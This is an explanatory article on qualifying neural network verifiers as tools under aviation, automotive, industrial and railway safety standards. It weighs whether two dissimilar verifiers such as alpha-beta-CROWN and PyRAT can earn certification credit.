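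A TQL-5 tool takes less effort to qualify than a TQL-1 tool because it must meet only 14 objectives instead of 76, according to *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) from the Forum for Aeronautical Software (FAS), a joint user group of RTCA and EUROCAE. TQL-5 treats the tool as a black box and requires no evidence about how its developers built it.

A neural network verifier cannot change the network, so it falls under criterion 2 or 3. If its proof only replaces the robustness analysis an engineer would otherwise do, criterion 3 applies. If the applicant uses the proof to justify running fewer tests, the tool falls under criterion 2. Pothon gives proof tools as an example of this second case.

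A tool does not need to be qualified if someone verifies its output independently. Replaying the witness verifies a SAT verdict, so the dispute about dissimilar tools is over whether a second tool's UNSAT verdict can verify the first tool's.

### The gap in DO-330

Section 11.5 of DO-330 lists dissimilar tools as an example of an "alternative method" for tool qualification but doesn't define what the method achieves. Companies that could not find a qualifiable tool on the market therefore asked whether two unqualified tools could replace one qualified tool.

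Pothon reports that members of the forum discussed this but could not agree on an information paper, decided that the topic was outside the group's scope and withdrew the proposal. He published his own analysis in October 2015, with reviewers from Airbus and the tool company AdaCore, and labelled it as his personal view.

The forum later agreed on part of an answer. FAS's *FTP1018 DO-330/ED-215 Section 11.5 Dissimilar Tools* (2017) says that using dissimilar tools is not an alternate method of qualification. An alternate method would be another way to meet DO-330's objectives once the applicant knows the TQL. Dissimilar tools matter earlier, because using them can change whether a tool needs qualification and at which level. Pothon had already argued this, partly in the same words. FTP1018 doesn't say which levels result, and the forum's papers are not official policy.

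No authority seems to have filled in the missing levels. EASA's AMC 20-115D does not mention dissimilar tools. EUROCAE's *WG-117*, which is preparing future aviation software standards with RTCA, lists only one deliverable, a planning report from December 2025. EUROCAE's *Forum for Aeronautical Software (FAS)* page points to corrections for the existing documents, including DO-330, but the 2011 text is still in force.

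An applicant who wants credit for two tools therefore has to negotiate it with the certification authority. Pothon advises submitting the reasons and the evidence of dissimilarity as early as possible in the plan for software aspects of certification, where the applicant describes how the project will comply.

### Pothon's conditions for dissimilarity

To receive credit for dissimilarity, two tools must first satisfy the same operational requirements. If they check different features, neither confirms the other's results. For neural network verifiers, this limits any credit to the queries on which both reach a verdict.

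Pothon takes the remaining conditions largely from DO-330 and its list of frequently asked questions:

- **Protection.** Neither tool may be able to alter the other's output. This matters most when both run on the same workstation.
- **Separate development.** Different people must build the tools in separate development processes. They may work for the same organisation, but showing that they worked independently can take more records than an ordinary qualification.
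- **A different technical approach.** Depending on what the tools do, the second may need to reach its answer by another method, as when someone checks the solution of an equation by a different calculation.
- **No common code.** The tools cannot share components such as libraries. Even two tools written in the same language might fail, because they would use the same compiler or interpreter.

DO-330 presents separate development and a different approach as possible ways to keep two tools from making the same error. Pothon's ban on shared code is his own strict reading of that goal. His reading is sensible because ten false proofs on average-pooling networks came from a library that two separately developed verifiers shared.

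### What two dissimilar tools earn

Aircraft designers already get credit for redundancy in the aircraft itself. Under ARP4754A, the guideline for developing aircraft systems, designers must normally develop a function at level A if its failure would be catastrophic. If the catastrophe would occur only when two independent items both fail, they may develop both at level B instead. The same reasoning would seem to allow two tools at TQL-2 in place of one at TQL-1.

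Pothon rejects the analogy. Both versions of redundant software fly on the aircraft, whereas two tools leave only one piece of software on board. Many tool errors also do no harm, since a code generator that crashes produces nothing to install. An error matters only if the output is wrong and no later step catches it. He therefore works through each criterion separately:

| Tool | Software level | One tool | Two dissimilar tools |
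|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 (code generator) | A to D | TQL-1 to TQL-4 | first generator unqualified; second generator plus checker at TQL-5 |
| Criterion 2 | A and B | TQL-4 | both at TQL-5 |
| Criterion 2 | C and D | TQL-5 | one at TQL-5, the other unqualified |
| Criterion 3 | A to D | TQL-5 | one at TQL-5, the other unqualified |

In the first row, two generators translate the same design model into source code, and a checker compares the results. The first generator needs no qualification because the rest of the chain verifies its output. However, two identical programs may both depart from the design, the coding standard or the software architecture. The checker therefore has to do far more than compare files, and Pothon expects its requirements to be harder to write than those of a single generator. He reports success mainly with simple output such as configuration files and databases.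 The same limit applies to verifiers, because two tools can correctly prove a property that someone specified incorrectly.

The saving is most useful for Criterion 2 tools at levels A and B. TQL-4 requires the developers' records of how they designed and checked the tool, which a commercial vendor may not have or may refuse to share. Using two tools at TQL-5 avoids this problem because the applicant can write the operational requirements and run the tests. Pothon also mentions using a single tool with a suitable service history, but he considers the benefit small because few commercial tools have one.

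### "n x 0 = 0"

Pothon argues that for criterion 3, an unqualified tool earns no credit, so several unqualified tools also earn none ("n x 0 = 0 for any n"). Qualification is meant to show that a tool is at least as trustworthy as the process it replaces, and without it the applicant hasn't shown this for either tool. One tool must therefore be qualified at TQL-5, and once it is, the second adds no credit.

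Pothon's rule is too strong as a claim about evidence. Two unqualified tools can still be better evidence than one, and he concedes that using several may help to detect errors. The rule makes more sense as a matter of what an authority can assess. It can assess a test record, but it has little basis for assessing two programs when nobody has documented their error rates or how much their errors overlap.

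Pothon reports that authorities have also departed from the rule in practice, accepting two unqualified tools for simple, systematic jobs such as comparing new test results with old ones. A file-comparison program could miss a difference, so in theory it needs qualification. But these programs are so widely used that qualification tests would be unlikely to find any remaining errors, and running a second program may add more confidence than qualifying the first.

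Neural network verifiers don't fit this exception well. File comparison is simple, and its tools have been used heavily for decades, whereas the yearly competition still exposes errors in many verifiers.

His overall conclusion is that the benefits of dissimilar tools are "generally very low".

### Using the second tool to qualify the first

Pothon describes another arrangement, which may suit neural network verifiers better than running two tools on every query. The applicant qualifies verifier A and uses verifier B only to check A's answers on the qualification tests. The applicant then has to run the second tool only for qualification, instead of every time the network changes.

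Whether B needs qualification depends on A's level. If A is at TQL-5, Pothon thinks that B does not need to be qualified, because the quality of the requirements and the choice of tests matter more than the program that checks the answers. If A is at TQL-1 to TQL-4, FAS confirms that a tool used in its qualification must itself be qualified unless someone verifies the tool's output. TQL-5 is enough for B because B cannot insert an error into A.

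This arrangement does not lower A's level. It also has the weaknesses of any cross-check, so tests with planted violations or known answers are a better reference where they exist. B is most useful on test networks whose answers are unknown.

### The conditions applied to a real pair

Alpha-beta-CROWN and PyRAT looked like the best general pair among the 2026 competition entrants. Here is how they measure up against Pothon's conditions:

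| Condition | What the pair offers | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| Same requirements | Both read standard network and property files and look for violations | Only on networks that both support |
| Protection | Each can run on its own machine, with results written to separate storage | Yes, with little effort |
| Separate development | One team led from the University of Illinois, one at CEA-List in France, with no visible overlap | Probably, but the applicant needs records |
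| Different approach | Backward linear bounds against zonotopes, though both split cases and share the upper line for ReLU | Mostly |
| No common code | No stated solver or bounding library in common, but both use Python | Doubtful |

The last condition is the hardest to meet. A strict assessor could reject alpha-beta-CROWN and PyRAT because both run on the Python interpreter. PyRAT is also closed source, so the applicant would need CEA-List's help to list the libraries inside it. Replacing PyRAT with CORA, which runs in MATLAB, would remove the shared language but leave many more of alpha-beta-CROWN's proofs without a second verdict. Alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT would clearly fail the condition, since both get their bounds from auto_LiRPA.

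Suppose that an assessor accepts the pair anyway. If the applicant uses the proofs to reduce testing at software level A or B, two qualifications at TQL-5 replace one at TQL-4 under Pothon's table. This could save significant work, because a university team is unlikely to have kept the development records that TQL-4 requires. At levels C and D, or if the proofs replace only the robustness analysis, one verifier still needs TQL-5, and adding the other doesn't lower that requirement.

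To qualify even one verifier at TQL-5, the applicant has to list the networks, layer types and modes the tool must handle, and then test it against that list. The list needs some care, because a requirement as broad as "supports average pooling" might lead to a test in which the window's width equals its stride, and that test would have missed the old auto_LiRPA bug. Including overlapping windows in the requirement would have prompted a test that exposes it.

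The qualification also applies to a fixed version of the tool. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a verifier for ordinary software, describes a tension between DO-330 and the active development of a research tool, because each release that changes the tool's capabilities may require requalification. Neural network verifiers change at least as quickly. An applicant with two qualified tools would have to freeze or requalify both.

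Formal tools can nevertheless be qualified. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* explains that such tools had rarely been qualified, so the agency's Langley Research Center, encouraged by the US Federal Aviation Administration, investigated whether it was feasible. *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers* (2026) reports that qualification kits now exist for model checkers, programs that explore every state a system can reach. They include one for the open-source checker Kind 2 and others from MathWorks.

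### Road vehicles: detection lowers the required confidence

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, starts instead from how likely someone is to notice a tool's error. Part 8 requires the developer to make two assessments for each use of a tool.

Tool impact is TI1 if a malfunction could neither introduce an error into a safety-related product nor hide one, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection is TD1 if there is high confidence that the process will prevent or detect the malfunction, TD2 if confidence is medium, and TD3 in all other cases. The two combine into a tool confidence level (TCL):

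| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. The standard accepts redundant tools as one way to detect an error, along with other process steps and plausibility checks inside the tool.

A single neural network verifier with nothing to check its proofs would be rated TI2 and TD3, which gives TCL3. If the developer requires a second UNSAT verdict and can justify high confidence that the second tool would expose a false proof, the ratings improve to TD1 and TCL1. Neither verifier then needs qualification, a result that Pothon's "n x 0 = 0" rules out in aviation.

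The standard's weak point is that it attaches no number to the word "high", and the figures from Knight and Leveson's student programs don't apply to verifiers. TD3 would have been the accurate rating for alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT on average pooling, because they shared a bug. A developer using the same two tools could reasonably claim TD1 for one kind of network and only TD3 for another.

Proof tools used in car development have also gone through ordinary qualification. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes the assessment of NuSMV, a model checker. The developers treated the tool as a black box and validated it on test cases with the control program they wanted to verify. They also restricted who could use it, to reduce the risk of operating mistakes.

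*Beyond TÜV*, a trade-press article in Embedded Computing Design, similarly says that ISO 26262 permits different qualification processes in some circumstances, while DO-330 requires test tools that could miss errors to follow the DO-330 process. Road-vehicle developers have more room to argue for a cross-check, but also more responsibility for judging it correctly.

### Industrial equipment and railways

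IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts offline tools into three classes. T1 tools, such as text editors, cannot affect the executable code. T2 tools, such as neural network verifiers, support testing or verification and may fail to reveal a defect. T3 tools produce output that can end up in the executable code.

For T2 and T3 tools, part 3 of the standard requires an assessment of how far the project relies on the tool and how the tool could fail. If the assessment finds a failure that could affect the software, the developer must take measures against it. The standard's examples include avoiding known bugs, restricting which functions people use, checking the output, and using diverse tools for the same purpose. Cross-checking is therefore an accepted measure, but the standard assigns no fixed credit to it. Only T3 tools need direct evidence that they conform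 to their specification.

The railway software standard EN 50128 used the same three classes in its 2011 edition. For T3 tools, it accepted diverse redundant code as one way to detect faults the tool had introduced. CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards, replaced EN 50128 with EN 50716 in 2023, but many railway precedents come from projects under the older standard.

In their SAFECOMP paper *On the Adoption of Model Checking in Safety-Related Software Industry*, Fantechi and Gnesi (2011) asked whether an engineer can trust a model checker that reports a system to be safe. They knew of no qualified model checker. EN 50128 offered a "proven in use" route for tools with a long record in similar projects and no known failures, but this was hard to justify for model checkers because industry had only just begun to apply them to code.

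Fantechi and Gnesi's other proposal was diverse redundancy, which means repeating the verification with two independent model checkers and checking that the results match. Users of neural network verifiers can run the same cross-check today, with the strict acceptance rule. Fantechi and Gnesi proposed it as an alternative to qualification, so they would allow more than Pothon does. Their reason for doubting "proven in use" also still applies to neural network verifiers, which have been used in few projects.

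Industrial tool chains for interlockings, the systems that prevent conflicting train movements at junctions, use diversity more selectively. Prover Technology and Systerel, which supply such tool chains, have used separately written translators to convert the interlocking program into logical formulas. A solver then shows that the two translations are equivalent. The solver also proves the safety property, and a separate program checks a record of that proof.

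The railway design uses a second tool for the translation, which has no other check, and a proof checker for the reasoning. A long search therefore needs to succeed only once, whereas an ordinary cross-check of two neural network verifiers runs the search twice. A similar design could help with Marabou's certificates, which don't cover preprocessing. Two independent preprocessors could simplify the query, and a solver could check that their results agree.

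### What the guidance for machine learning adds

DO-178C expects engineers to trace source code back to requirements that people wrote. Nobody writes the weights of a neural network that way, so aviation bodies are preparing separate guidance. Most of it was still in draft in late 2026:

| Text | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | AI that assists people or cooperates with them | Published in 2024 |
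| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds advanced automation, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Released in June 2026 for consultation |
| EASA's first proposed AI rules | General standards for assurance, human factors and ethics | Comments closed in March 2026; responses pending in September |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Development of aircraft and air traffic systems with machine learning | Draft in late October 2026, with publication due by 31 December |
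| ForMuLA report | Formal methods as evidence for a learned model | Published in 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks | Published in 2023 |

EASA's concept papers describe what it expects from applicants while it prepares formal rules. In Issue 02, EASA asks applicants to show that a trained model is stable and robust, an objective that a verifier's proof could support. EASA opened the draft of Issue 03 for comment for ten weeks and says it is the last concept paper planned under the current AI roadmap. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that a second rule proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

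According to a 2026 EASA discussion paper, an AI-based tool may not need qualification if its outputs are fully and independently verified. If a safety-related activity relies on an output without that verification, the applicant should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This repeats the logic of DO-178C and leaves open the important question of whether a second unqualified tool counts as independent verification. An applicant could argue that it does, but Pothon would reply that the second tool's verdict is itself an unverified output.

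EASA and Collins Aerospace explored formal methods in *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA, 2023). Their example was a network that estimates how long a mechanical component will last, and the properties they considered included stability under small input changes. Collins also supplied networks of this kind to the verification competition as the collins_rul_cnn benchmark, where PyRAT confirmed all of alpha-beta-CROWN's proofs. A cross-check is therefore practical for at least one application that a manufacturer has discussed with a regulator, but the high confirmation rate does not show how much certification credit it would receive.

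ED-324, called ARP6983 by SAE International, is likely to matter most for aircraft manufacturers. SAE and EUROCAE received about 1,800 comments in the first SAE ballot, which closed in April 2025. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. On 27 October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gave a target of the end of 2026.

*ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), a slide presentation for the US aviation authority, describes the committee's seventh draft. The first issue covers only supervised models that stop learning before deployment, and only functions up to development assurance level C. The slides mention neither neural network verifiers nor tool qualification. The details may have changed in the final text.

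If the published standard keeps that limit and relies on DO-330's existing levels, Pothon's most useful case would not apply. Two verifiers at TQL-5 can replace one at TQL-4 only at levels A and B, which the first issue excludes. At level C, a single verifier already needs only TQL-5, so a second would add assurance without lowering the required qualification level.

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) also applies outside aviation. It describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness properties of neural networks. It does not set up a certification scheme, so it gives no credit for using either one verifier or two. An applicant can cite it to support a method but would still have to address tool qualification under the standard that governs the product.

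### Should agreement earn more credit?

Fantechi and Gnesi would accept two independent model checkers as an alternative to qualifying one, and ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 recognise redundant tools as protection against tool errors. One reason to give credit is that a cross-check runs on the applicant's own network, whereas qualification tests use examples chosen beforehand. If a bug affects only an unusual combination of layers, the cross-check may reveal it even if the qualification tests did not.

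Pothon argues against giving this credit, at least for criterion 3. He objects mainly to crediting tools about which the applicant has shown nothing. A National Academies Press book quotes DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, on redundant airborne software: "The degree of dissimilarity and hence the degree of protection is not usually measurable." Developers who wanted credit for diverse versions had to argue their case and get approval.

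Some verification researchers are also unwilling to rely on agreement between verifiers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general software verifiers on 912 queries about code that implements neural networks. One of them, PeSCo, wrongly reported safety in around 17% of cases. Such verdicts are usually validated by running an ensemble of other verifiers, but the researchers decided against this because the ensemble could also be wrong. They scored the tools only against answers they already knew. A safety engineer usually has no such answers for their own network, so this is a stronger reason to test a pair of tools beforehand on queries with known answers than to drop the second tool.

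The measurement objection is weaker for neural network verifiers than it was for airborne software in 1992. An engineer can plant violations and count how often the second tool repeats the first one's false proofs. Such a count would have disqualified the pairing of alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT for networks with average pooling. A fair rule could grant credit to a specific pair of tools, on specific kinds of network, after a test like this. But strong verifiers now give very few false proofs on such tests, so a clean result reveals little about how often both tools would give the same false proof.

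For aviation, checking the proof itself looks like a better use of the applicant's money. In *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification*, Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues (2017) tried two routes with the model checker Kind 2. In the first, they prepared a qualification package for Kind 2 itself. In the second, Kind 2 wrote a certificate for each proof and a much simpler checker verified it, so only the checker would need qualification. The second route satisfies the existing rule about independently verified output, so it needs no special allowance for dissimilar tools. Neural network verifiers can use this route only when they produce complete certificates, which even Marabou does for only some queries.
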